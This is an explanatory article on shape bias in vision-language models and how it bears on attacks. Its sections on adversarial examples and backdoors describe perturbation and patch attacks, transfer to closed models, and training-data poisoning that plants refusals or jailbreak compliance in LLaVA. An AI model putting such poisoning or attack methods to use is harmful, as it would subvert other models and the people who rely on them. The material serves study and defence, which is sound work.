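# Shape bias in vision-language models and its use in adversarial and backdoor attacks

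## What are shape bias, adversarial examples and backdoors?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input, and most current designs output text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read documents and answer questions about a scene. Shape bias is the degree to which a model recognises objects by their outlines and contours rather than by surface patterns such as fur, scales or brickwork. The measure comes from research on image classifiers, which assign each image one label from a fixed list.

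Shape bias matters for security because shapes can be used in two common kinds of attack on image models. An attacker can alter an input so that a normally trained model misinterprets it (an adversarial example), or tamper with training so that the model misbehaves whenever a certain pattern appears (a backdoor).

### From pixels to an answer

Most VLMs have three parts: a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder turns the image into vectors, which are lists of numbers. It first cuts the image into a grid of square patches, 16 × 16 pixels each in an example from Vo's textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026). It flattens each patch into a row of pixel values and multiplies that row by a learned matrix to get one vector per patch. Several layers of self-attention then update each patch's vector with information from the others. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy,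 Beyer et al., 2020) showed that this design, the vision transformer, could compete with convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the older standard, which slide small filters across the image. Combining information across patches matters for shape because an outline usually runs across many patches, while a texture repeats inside a few.

The connector converts the encoder's vectors into the format the language model uses for words. It can be as simple as the single learned matrix in LLaVA, a widely used open VLM described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). The later LLaVA-1.5 resizes each image to 336 × 336 pixels and cuts it into a 24 × 24 grid of patches, so its language model receives 576 visual vectors per image, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026).

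The language model then processes those vectors in one sequence with the words of the question and writes the answer a word or word-piece at a time. It has no other access to the picture, so it cannot recover anything the encoder leaves out. Even so, the encoder can be far smaller than the language model. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) joined an encoder of about 400 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to GLM-5.2, a language model with 743 billion, and trained only a 50-million-parameter connector between them. A simple linear test on the connector's output could already tell object patches from background patches, and the language model's 78 layers improved on it only slightly. In that system, at least, the small visual part did most of the recognising, which makes it a natural place to look for weaknesses.

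Most current VLMs use a pretrained visual encoder, but some newer ones have no separate encoder. Chen, Ni and colleagues found in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) that when image patches go straight into the language model, its early layers do the encoder's work. Gemma 4 12B is a production model without a separate encoder (Ge, Li and Qiu, *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, 2026).

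Many of those encoders come from CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, trained together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step compared every image with every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs, then adjusted both networks to make the vectors of true pairs more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way.

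CLIP can classify pictures without a fixed list of labels. The user writes each candidate class into a sentence, such as "A photo of a cat.", and the text encoder turns the sentences into vectors. CLIP then compares the image's vector v with each sentence's vector t and converts the similarities into probabilities:

P(class k) = exp(s · cos(v, tₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos(v, tⱼ))

Here s is a scaling factor that CLIP learned in training, and the sum runs over all the candidate classes. CLIP chooses the class with the highest probability. It reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. A VLM such as LLaVA keeps only CLIP's image encoder and uses a language model to write its answers.

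### The cue-conflict test

An ordinary photograph of a cat has both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so a correct answer doesn't show which of the two a model used. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) separated them with cue-conflict images, which have the shape of one class and the texture of another. The best-known example is a cat with elephant skin.

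They made the images by style transfer, which runs an object photograph and a texture picture through a trained image network. It records which visual features appear where in the photograph, but only how strongly features occur together across the whole texture picture, regardless of position. An algorithm then adjusts the pixels of a new image step by step until its layout matches the photograph and its texture statistics match the texture picture.

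The object photographs showed single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as bird, bottle, car and truck. The 48 texture pictures were mostly close-ups of skin or fur or, for man-made objects, pictures of many copies of the same object, since a mass of bottles looks like a texture. Geirhos and colleagues defined shape as all the contours that describe an object's form, including those inside the silhouette. They kept only source pictures that all four CNNs in the study had classified correctly, so that a network's answer to a combined image could not be explained by its failure to recognize one of the sources. Combining the objects and textures produced 1,280 images.

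Ten people and the four networks then sorted the same images into the 16 categories. The people saw each image for a fraction of a second, and their instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture. The score compares two kinds of answer:

shape bias = shape accuracy / (shape accuracy + texture accuracy)

Shape accuracy is the share of images for which the model's answer names the class of the shape, and texture accuracy is the share for which it names the class of the texture. Shape bias is shape accuracy divided by the sum of the two, so a model that names the shape class on 48% of images and the texture class on 32% has a shape bias of 48 / (48 + 32) = 60%. The other 20% of images, where the model names a third class, don't count. The calculation also excludes 80 images whose shape and texture belong to the same class (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the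 World Differently?*, 2024).

People scored 96%. ResNet-50, a common CNN, scored 22% after ordinary training on ImageNet, and the other three networks scored between 17% and 43%. The 22% and 96% scores are the usual reference points, and most VLMs fall between them. Gavrikov and colleagues measured 53% to 74% on multiple-choice questions.

Training data can change a network's shape bias even when the architecture stays the same. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, its shape bias was 81%, up from 22% with the original pictures. Texture was no longer a useful clue, so the network learned to rely more on shape.

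The formula also ignores images on which the model names neither the shape nor the texture. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained a ResNet-50 that named the shape on 11.7% of images and the texture on 48.4%. This gives a shape bias of 19.5%, but the network named neither on about 40% of images. A model that named the shape on 6% of images and the texture on 4% would have a shape bias of 60%, the same as the model in the worked example, despite naming neither on the other 90%. This is one of several criticisms of the test, and careful studies therefore report accuracy alongside shape bias.

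### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model errs, usually while people still see the original content. In the classic form the attacker changes every pixel by a small amount. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, write the task as an optimisation problem. Given an image x and a wrong class ŷ, find the altered image x̂ that

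maximises log P(ŷ | x̂), subject to ‖x − x̂‖∞ ≤ ε

The second half limits the size of the perturbation, which is the change to the image. The symbol ‖·‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single pixel value. With ε = 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. To solve the problem, the attacker calculates for every pixel whether a slightly higher or lower value would make the wrong class more probable, moves all the pixels a little in that direction, trims whatever exceeds the limit, and repeats. Each change is tiny, but there are many thousands of them, all making the wrong class more probable. The limit is a stand-in for what people can see, but a change within it can still be visible, and one that exceeds it can still look natural.

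An adversarial patch is a visible, localised pattern that an attacker places in a scene. The attack limits the area that changes, but not how much each pixel within it may change. Brown and colleagues trained a printable sticker to make classifiers answer "toaster". They optimised it over many background photographs, positions, sizes and rotations so that it would work in new scenes. The classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but with the sticker next to the banana it answered "toaster" with 99% confidence. A picture of a real toaster, pasted into images in the same way, worked much less well. Brown and colleagues think the patch works because a classifier has to give one label to a picture that may contain several things. It therefore learns to find the most salient one, and the patch is more salient to the network than any real object.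 People can see the sticker but may take it for art, and a version disguised as a tie-dyed peace sign kept much of its effect.

The calculations above need the model's parameters, which the makers of commercial systems do not release. Attackers get around this through transfer, in which an attack built on one model also works on another. Adversarial examples often transfer to models with a different architecture or different training data, and sometimes even to a different kind of learning algorithm, according to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). However, when Brown and colleagues tried their sticker on a phone app they had not trained it against, it worked only if it filled a large part of the picture. Transfer seems to work better between similar models, and *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) cites work that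 found similar perturbations across related architectures. This is a particular concern for VLMs because so many of them use a CLIP encoder whose parameters anyone can download.

In adversarial training, one of the main defences, the developer produces adversarial examples during training and trains the model to label them correctly. This can reduce accuracy on ordinary images, and it protects against only a narrow range of attacks. Hermann and colleagues point to evidence that a model hardened against perturbations under one kind of size limit may still fail on other changes that people cannot see. Brown and colleagues expected large patches to get past defences built for small perturbations.

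### Backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger can be a pattern, an object, a phrase or some property of the whole image. A structured trigger consists of regular forms, such as stripes, triangles or lettering, rather than random noise.

*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on two open VLMs, distinguishes attackers who control the training process from attackers who can only add examples to the training data. Adding examples is often enough to create a backdoor. Each poisoned example pairs an image or question containing the trigger with the answer the attacker wants, such as a refusal to help. Training adjusts the model to reproduce the answers in its data, and on the poisoned examples the trigger is the best predictor of the answer. The poisoning rate, which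 is the share of training data that is poisoned, can be small. Most of the benchmark's main results use about 1%.

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and the attacker needs it to stay high because a visible drop could lead someone to inspect the model. In one of the benchmark's tests, a trigger blended into the image made LLaVA-1.5-7B give the planted refusal on 97.3% of triggered inputs and on none of the clean ones. The model scored 75.1 on ordinary visual questions, against 76.7 for the unpoisoned model. Not every pattern in the poisoned data becomes a working trigger. A patch trigger in the style of BadNets, an early backdoor attack, had an ASR of zero on the same task at the same poisoning rate.

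An ASR is also hard to interpret without a baseline. On the benchmark's jailbreak task, where the planted behaviour is to comply with harmful requests, the patch trigger reached an ASR of 32.3%. The unpoisoned LLaVA already complied with 35.6% of those requests, so the backdoor did not increase compliance.

An adversarial example exploits what a model has already learned, while a backdoor adds something to what it learns. An attacker making an adversarial example has to search for a pattern that works on the existing model, whereas one planting a backdoor can choose the pattern but has to get it into the training. A new model trained from scratch on clean data would not have the backdoor, but it would probably still be vulnerable to adversarial examples because, as Hermann and colleagues note, adversarial perturbations reflect real features of the training data. The two attacks can look alike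 from the outside. The toaster sticker produces the same wrong answer in almost any scene, much as a trigger does, although nobody had tampered with the classifier.

### The model's bias and people's bias

How useful a shape is to an attacker depends on the model's bias, which determines what fools it, and on people's bias, which determines what they fail to notice, or at least what does not change their minds. When Geirhos and colleagues showed ResNet-50 an image of a cat with elephant skin, it gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, although the outline was still a cat's. Almost everyone still sees a cat in that picture, so changing the surface can greatly change a texture-biased model's output without changing a person's answer. To fool a model that relies on contours, an attacker may have to change the contours, which people also rely on.

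The 96% figure reflects only how people named the objects, because the experiment didn't ask them whether anything looked odd. Few people would overlook elephant skin on a cat, so an attacker who wants to go unnoticed needs to do more than keep the object's outline intact.

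## Do vision-language models recognise objects by shape or by texture?

When shape and texture conflict, VLMs name the shape more often than the texture, but they favour shape much less strongly than people do. The fullest evidence comes from Gavrikov and colleagues, who ran the cue-conflict test on 23 VLMs from 2023 and 2024, including commercial systems such as OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 and open models such as the LLaVA family. Most of the VLMs had a shape bias of around 60%, compared with 96% for people and 22% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

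Gavrikov and colleagues tested each model on the 1,280 cue-conflict images in two tasks. In the question-answering task, the prompt was "Which option best describes the image?", followed by the 16 classes as lettered options and an instruction to reply with the letter only. In the captioning task, the prompt was "Describe the image. Keep your response short." Because a caption can mention anything, they used a separate text model to turn each caption and each class name into a vector, then chose the class whose vector was closest to the caption's. They also used another language model to list every class that the caption mentioned.

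Shape bias averaged 61.6% on questions and 63.9% on captions, so the task made little difference to it. Accuracy is the share of images where the answer matches either the shape or the texture class, and it was 78.9% on questions and 71.0% on captions. InternVL-Chat 1.1, one of the strongest open models, had a shape bias of 68.3% and an accuracy of 89.3% on questions. It named the shape on about 61% of the images and the texture on about 28%.

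GPT-4V had a shape bias of only 47.9% on multiple-choice questions. It refused to answer about 10% of them, but the formula excludes refusals, so they can't explain the low score. Its captioning score of 53.6% is easier to explain, because the scoring method assigned a class even to the 60.4% of its captions that mentioned none of the 16 classes. Without those captions, its shape bias was 62.9%, close to that of the other models. Four models ignored the instruction to pick a letter, so they have only captioning scores. Two of them, Qwen-VL Chat and UForm-Gen Chat, scored about 38%, the lowest in the study.

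Language model size had no consistent effect on shape bias. In the LLaVA-NeXT family, shape bias in question answering fell slightly with size, from 59.2% at 7 billion parameters to 56.0% at 34 billion. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, barely changed the shape bias of LLaVA-1.5.

### What the language model adds

CLIP's ViT-L/14, the vision transformer that many of these VLMs use as their encoder, has a shape bias of about 60% when it classifies images by itself. To find out whether VLMs simply inherit this bias, Gavrikov and colleagues compared 11 VLMs with their encoders, which classified the images in CLIP's usual way, by similarity to the class names.

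Adding a language model to an image encoder can move its preference towards either shape or texture, and there is little sign that it generally moves it towards shape. The VLMs' shape bias differed from that of their encoders by between −9.5 and +7.4 percentage points. Only four of the 11 differences were statistically significant, two in each direction, and the average of all 11 is close to zero. Gavrikov and colleagues stress that most of the VLMs in the study scored above 60%, but some of the high scorers started from a different encoder. InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B had the highest shape bias when answering questions, 73.8%, and its encoder already scored 66.4%.

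Two systems with the same shape bias can still disagree about individual images. For this reason the comparison also includes error consistency, which measures how often two systems are right and wrong on the same images, corrected for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

An answer counts as right here if it names the shape. Suppose a VLM and its encoder each name the shape on 55% of the images. They would agree on about 50.5% of the images by chance. If they agree on 90%, κ is (0.90 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.80 (80%). The κ values for the 11 pairs ranged from 51.4% to 78.7%, so even the closest pair disagreed on roughly one image in ten.

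Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that the encoder's vectors contain information about both shape and texture, and that the language model and the prompt together determine which one the answer reflects. Part of the disagreement may arise simply because CLIP's own classification uses a single vector for the whole image, while a model such as LLaVA-1.5 gives its language model one vector per patch.

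In three models that reliably answered with a single letter, Gavrikov and colleagues measured the probability of every option and found that nearly all of it went to one letter. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape class and the texture class were the two most probable options on only 17.7% of images, so the class the model didn't choose was usually not even second. A shape bias of 60% therefore means that the model chooses shape on about six in ten of the images where it names either class, not that it weighs the cues 60 to 40 on each image. Nobody has worked out what determines which cue a model follows. Gavrikov and colleagues looked at images on which all the models agreed and found no obvious pattern.

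Instruction training may make captions less likely to mention both cues without changing which cue they usually mention. LLaVA-1.5 is trained in two stages. The first adjusts only the connector, and the second also adjusts the language model, using examples of instructions and good responses. The share of the 7B model's captions that mentioned more than one of the 16 classes fell from 14.5% after the first stage to 7.0% after the second, while its shape bias barely changed, from 61.8% to 61.4%.

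### Shifting the preference with words and with pixels

Because a VLM takes instructions, a user can ask it to attend to one cue. Gavrikov and colleagues replaced the neutral question with "Identify the primary shape in the image." or the same sentence with "texture" in place of "shape". Asking for shape often changed little, which suggests that the models already favoured shape, while asking for texture had a larger effect. Synonyms of the two words also worked to a degree. "Pattern", which a thesaurus lists as a synonym of both, tended to push answers towards texture.

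They then automated the search for better prompts. A separate language model wrote a prompt, received the resulting shape bias and accuracy, and tried again. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, the search found prompts that gave a shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72%. The neutral question gave 68.3%, so the prompts moved the model further toward texture than toward shape. Accuracy hardly changed, so the model was switching between cues and not just failing to recognise shapes. However, the search used the same images as the final measurement, so the prompts may have different effects on other images.

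Even with the best texture prompt, about half of decisions still followed shape. People also find it hard to ignore shape. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to name the texture and disregard the shape, human shape bias fell only from 96% to about 70%. This drop was similar in size to the one the searched prompts produced, but it started from a much higher level.

Changing the image has a far stronger effect. Adding random noise to every pixel hides fine surface detail but leaves large outlines visible. This noise raised the shape bias of LLaVA-NeXT 7B from 59.2% to as much as 89.5%. Cutting the image into small patches and shuffling them breaks up the outlines but keeps the texture inside each patch. With 28 × 28 patches, the same model's shape bias fell to 8.4%. The shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 reached 91.7% with noise and fell to 6.1% with shuffled patches.

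Both treatments reduced accuracy, and at the extremes they no longer test preference. Once noise has wiped out a texture, a model that names the shape is using the only cue left. Before that point, though, accuracy on one cue rose as accuracy on the other fell, so the model was shifting between cues. The difference between changing the words and changing the pixels matters for security because an attacker often controls the image but not the question.

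Prompts had a smaller effect when an image's coarse structure conflicted with its fine detail. Gavrikov and colleagues built 1,200 images by combining the low frequencies of one photograph, which carry its broad areas of light and dark, with the high frequencies of another, which carry its fine detail. InternVL-Chat 1.1's preference for the low-frequency picture ranged only from 32.9% to 38.6% across prompts found by search. The model mostly followed the fine detail, although it was among the most shape-biased in the study. These two results are compatible because a sharp contour is also fine detail.

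### Where the preference comes from

One explanation for the difference between VLMs and older classifiers is that learning from captions teaches a network about shape. CLIP gives mixed support for this. Gavrikov and colleagues also tested a version of CLIP whose image network is a ResNet-50, a type of CNN. Its shape bias was 20.8%, slightly below the 22.2% they measured for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels, so training on image-text pairs did not increase shape bias in the CNN. CLIP's large vision transformers scored about 60%. Architecture alone doesn't explain this higher score either, because a vision transformer trained on labelled images scored 45.4%, above the CNNs but below CLIP's transformers.

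A network can also lose its preference for shape. After further training on ImageNet labels, the shape bias of CLIP's ViT-L/14 at 336-pixel resolution dropped from 59.8% to 32.1%, while its accuracy on the cue-conflict images stayed about the same. Training on a thousand classes, many of them closely related, seems to reward attention to texture. Adapting a CLIP encoder to a classification task may therefore make it much more texture-biased, and its accuracy may not reveal the change.

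The preference also changes as CLIP trains. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, followed an open version of CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder from random initialisation to epoch 65, an epoch being one pass through the training data. At each stage they checked whether a cue-conflict image was closer to a sentence for its shape class or to one for its texture class. Texture bias was strong in the early epochs and then declined steadily, while accuracy on ordinary images kept rising. The agreement between the model's image similarities and people's ratings of image quality also peaked early and then fell.

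Hernández-Cámara and colleagues interpret this as a move from local, low-level features to more abstract ones based on shape. They also found that the model became less sensitive to noise over the same period. The order of events is the useful finding, because the correlations between the curves (e.g. 0.85 between texture bias and agreement with quality ratings) are weak evidence about causes. Any two quantities that drift in a steady direction during training will be correlated. The forced choice between two sentences is also a weaker test than the usual one with 16 classes, because even a model that has learned almost nothing must pick the shape or the texture, and so gets a bias score.

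*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that language can push a network towards shape even without captions. Ordinary labels identify the correct class but don't encode that a cat is more like a dog than a truck. The researchers supplied this information from a frozen language model. They tested ResNets and vision transformers as image classifiers, not VLMs.

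Their explicit method gives the language model a short description of each class. For every pair of images in a training batch, it computes how similar the classifier's vectors are and how similar the language model's vectors for the two class descriptions are. The classifier then minimises

L = L_cls + λ · (1/N²) ‖S_v − S_l‖²

Here L_cls is the usual penalty for wrong labels, N is the number of images in the batch, S_v is the table of similarities between the images, S_l is the table of similarities between their class descriptions, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The loss trains the classifier to give the right labels and to place images close together when their classes have similar descriptions. The implicit method drops the second term and instead passes the visual features through a block of the language model before the final classification layer.

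Gowda and colleagues made their own cue-conflict images, such as a car with the texture of a keyboard. The ordinary classifier relied mainly on texture, and both methods shifted it markedly towards shape. Both also lost less accuracy than it did as the researchers repainted test images more heavily in other styles. A plausible reason, which the study didn't test directly, is that animals or vehicles with similar descriptions can have very different surfaces, so surface patterns fit the language model's similarities poorly. The implicit method lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, from 77.0% to 74.1%.

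Together with the CLIP results, this suggests that training with language can produce shape bias, but not reliably. The effect depends on the architecture and on how language is used in training.

### Preferring a shape and being able to recognise it

A model can prefer shape to texture and still be poor at recognising shapes. The shape-bias score is a ratio, and *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that it can rise because the model has become worse at recognising texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that blanking out the background texture in the test images can also raise the score, even though the object's outline stays the same. Measuring how well a model recognises shapes requires a different test, in which only shape can lead to the right answer.

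Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025), in *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, built a test from the Large Shape and Texture dataset, which has more than 600,000 images. To get varied shapes, they took one colour channel of a photograph, turned it into black and white at a random brightness threshold and kept a large connected region. These irregular blobs are easy for people to tell apart but rarely look like any particular object. For comparison, they also used the outlines of familiar things such as people, cars and cats.

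Each test image has four panels. The model must pick which of panels B, C and D has the same shape as panel A, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The shape may appear in a new orientation and with a different texture inside and around it. The table gives the percentage of correct matches in four versions of the test.

| | Abstract shape, black and white, not rotated | Abstract shape, textured, not rotated | Abstract shape, textured and rotated | Familiar outline, textured and rotated |
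|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99 | 89 | 79 | 91 |
| Grok-2 Vision | 99 | 84 | 77 | 85 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97 | 73 | 63 | 79 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 94 | 67 | 61 | 63 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 78 | 58 | 77 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The models match plain shapes almost perfectly, so they understood the task. They do much worse when texture varies, and worse still when the shape is also rotated. Every model in the table finds familiar outlines easier than abstract ones, though the difference is slight for Qwen2-VL. People scored 100% throughout.

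The gap between familiar and abstract shapes suggests that the models depend on names and descriptions. Eppel and colleagues tested this by having one model describe each panel separately and a second model find the match from the descriptions alone. On the hardest version with abstract shapes, GPT-4o scored 77% from descriptions and 79% from the image, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 68% from descriptions and 58% from the image. They conclude that the models use little information about a shape beyond what they can put into words. The models can then easily confuse two blobs that both fit the description "bulky and curved", and can describe the same blob differently after it is rotated.

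The encoder retains some of the lost shape information. When Eppel and colleagues matched panels by the similarity of their CLIP vectors, they got 40% right on the hardest abstract version, not far above guessing. A small network trained to extract shape information from the same vectors got 80%. Networks trained from scratch on the matching task reached almost 100%, so the task itself is not unusually difficult. The problem seems to be what CLIP and VLMs learn to represent and use. Results were similar for photographs of three-dimensional objects, in which the same object appeared in different coatings, positions and surroundings. The models scored between 70% and 90%, and people scored 100%.

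IllusionBench tests a different skill, recognising a large shape made of smaller things. Hemmat, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, gave an image generator a black-and-white shape and a description of a scene, such as an ocean or a medieval village. The generator drew a natural-looking scene whose parts together form the shape. The 32,505 images are divided into sets for everyday objects, company logos and icons. Human annotators identified the shapes in 95.6% to 97.2% of the images they checked.

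Hemmat and colleagues tested 14 VLMs, including GPT-4o, Gemini Flash and several versions of LLaVA, and counted a shape as recognised if its name appeared anywhere in the answer. Naming the scene as well was not penalised, unlike in the cue-conflict test, where a texture answer counts against shape. Most of the models still recognised only 10% to 30% of the shapes, and nearly all were better at naming the scene. The experiment used only shapes that the model could identify in plain black and white, so unfamiliarity with the shapes doesn't explain the result.

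Hemmat and colleagues acknowledge that the human figure is not a fair baseline, because the annotators had instructions and worked examples while the models had only the prompt. Adding up to eight solved images to the prompt did little to help the models, though. Their performance rose and fell unpredictably, and they still tended to report the scene. Several of the same models had a shape bias of about 60% in Gavrikov and colleagues' study. Both results can hold because a cue-conflict image has one object outline and 16 possible answers, while an IllusionBench image is full of real objects that a model can report instead of the large shape.

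Vision-language models are similarly weak at geometry. The best models that Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues tested in *Forgotten Polygons* (2025) were right less than half the time on a basic shape-identification task.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a cue-conflict score for a 2026 frontier model, so the figure of about 60% describes systems that are two or three years old. The closest recent evidence concerns models' ability to recognise objects by shape. *BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, 2026) tested 26 VLMs, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, on full-colour pictures and plain silhouettes of the same objects. On a set of 1,160 Pokémon characters, GPT-4.1 fell from 79.0% in colour to 49.5% in silhouette, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 78.2% to 23.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell less, from 65.1% to 53.1%.

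The drop that Baranwal and colleagues call a "texture bias cliff" may not be due to texture alone, because a silhouette also removes colour, background and the contours inside the object, which Geirhos and colleagues counted as part of its shape. The silhouettes were also at most 200 pixels across, and Baranwal and colleagues note that low resolution may explain some errors. The size of the drop varied by model and dataset. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about 27% in both conditions, while 16 open models fell from 41.4% to 6.2% on ImageNet photographs but lost only one point on average on a set of thin objects. The study also reports that open models with 1 billion to 26 billion parameters did equally badly on Pokémon silhouettes, and attributes this to their architecture. The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because the best of these models could name only 13.4% of the characters in full colour,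 and a model can't name the silhouette of a character it hasn't learned.

Fine shape judgements were still hard for a later system, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview. It scored 49.7% on a set of simple visual puzzles, against 94.1% for adults, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*. In one puzzle, it chose a piece of the wrong shape to fill a gap in a honeycomb.

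Shapes nevertheless measurably influence the newest models' answers. *A Heart Means Recursion* (October 2026), which examines how a picture placed in a model's context changes its responses, reports that simple coloured shapes had an especially strong effect on frontier models, while smaller models were more sensitive to random noise and ordinary photographs. Shuffling a symbol's pixels, which destroys the shape but keeps the proportions of each colour, weakened the effect considerably, so colour alone cannot account for it. Rotating the symbol from upright also weakened the effect.

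## Does the standard test of shape bias measure what it claims to?

The cue-conflict test only partly measures what it claims to. It shows which cue a model follows when shape and texture disagree, at least on the one set of images that Geirhos and colleagues made. Since 2022, several groups have tested whether a high score also means that a model recognises shapes well or relies on them in ordinary photographs, as people often assume. They studied mostly image classifiers, and found that the score depends heavily on how the images look and is a poor guide to how well a model recognises shapes.

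Cue preference is which cue a model follows when shape and texture conflict. Cue sensitivity is how well it recognises a class from one cue alone. A model could identify every animal from its outline alone or its skin alone, yet answer "elephant" whenever it sees a cat with elephant skin. Its shape bias would be 0%, although its sensitivity to shape would be perfect. Reliance is how much accuracy a model loses on ordinary pictures when a cue is removed.

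### Problems with the images and the answers

In a cue-conflict image the texture covers the whole picture, including the background. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, suspected that this made models seem more biased toward texture than they are. Psychologists who study shape bias in children keep the texture inside the object. They show a child an unfamiliar object, give it a made-up name, and ask whether an object with the same shape or one with the same texture has that name too.

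Tartaglini and colleagues adapted this procedure for neural networks. Each trial used three images: an anchor, one with the same shape and one with the same texture. They ran all three through a network and compared the vectors from its second-to-last layer. If the anchor's vector was more similar to the shape match's, they counted a shape decision. This method counts every trial, whereas the original formula drops images that the model assigns to neither the shape class nor the texture class.

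They then faded the background texture to white in steps. With the full background, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose the shape match on only 2% of trials. With a white background, it chose shape slightly more often than texture, and the vision transformers, including CLIP's, chose shape on 70% to 80% of trials. The objects themselves stayed the same, so the change in score came from the area around them.

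The white-background scores probably overstate shape bias, though. An untrained ResNet-50 also strongly favoured shape, most likely because the anchor and its shape match covered exactly the same pixels. Moving the objects to random positions removed that overlap, and every model still chose shape more often than texture. With unfamiliar shapes and textures, the scores were lower, and some models preferred texture when the objects were large. The experiment therefore shows only that a single score can't settle whether networks are shape-biased.

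Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make the same criticism of the background and add two more. The first is that style transfer copies colour and fragments of contour as well as texture, especially for man-made objects, whose "texture" pictures showed many copies of the object. A boat with the texture of chairs contains recognisable bits of chair, and a network that answers "chair" may be using those bits.

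Kim and colleagues found signs of this leakage in the models' behaviour. They compared how well networks recognised each class in cue-conflict images, silhouettes and edge drawings. If style transfer separated the cues cleanly, accuracy on the shape cue would track accuracy on both the silhouettes and the edge drawings, and accuracy on the texture cue would track neither. Instead, accuracy on the shape cue mainly tracked accuracy on the edge drawings, and accuracy on the texture cue was partly correlated with accuracy on the shape tests.

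Burgert and colleagues also question the human results. Participants in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons of the 16 classes, so someone who noticed both a cat and elephant skin may have chosen the icon most similar to the outline. Tartaglini and colleagues had raised the same possibility in 2022. Neither group repeated the original experiment with written labels, so the size of the effect is unknown.

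People often can't identify the texture in cue-conflict images, which is another reason to doubt that the human score of 96% is purely a preference for shape. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture class of such images, the participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42% of the time. This may also help explain why participants in Geirhos and colleagues' study still mostly named the shape when told to name the texture.

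The strength of the two cues also varies from image to image, because style transfer gives no direct control over the mixture. In one example from Kim and colleagues, elephant texture nearly hides the shape of a keyboard, so a model's answer of "elephant" is little evidence of texture bias.

The last problem is that an ImageNet classifier ranks 1,000 labels, but the test considers only those that belong to its 16 categories. Suppose an image has the shape of a cat, and a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second. If "rabbit" is not a permitted answer, the test records "cat" and counts this as recognising the shape. Averaged over a set of ImageNet-trained CNNs, the top choice matched the shape on 4% of cue-conflict images with all labels allowed and on 20% with the restricted set. The restriction inflates accuracy more than it changes shape bias, at least for an ordinary ResNet-50, whose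 shape bias is 18% with all labels and 22% with the restricted set.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured how much models rely on each cue, instead of putting cues in conflict. They took 800 ordinary photographs from 16 categories, weakened one cue at a time, and recorded how much of its original accuracy each model kept. They disrupted shape by cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid breaks the overall outline but leaves large parts of the object whole, while a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up those parts, disrupting what they call local shape. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale.

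Twenty people saw the same images for a fifth of a second each and chose from a list of class names without icons. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that remained.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
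| Vision transformer trained on labels | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

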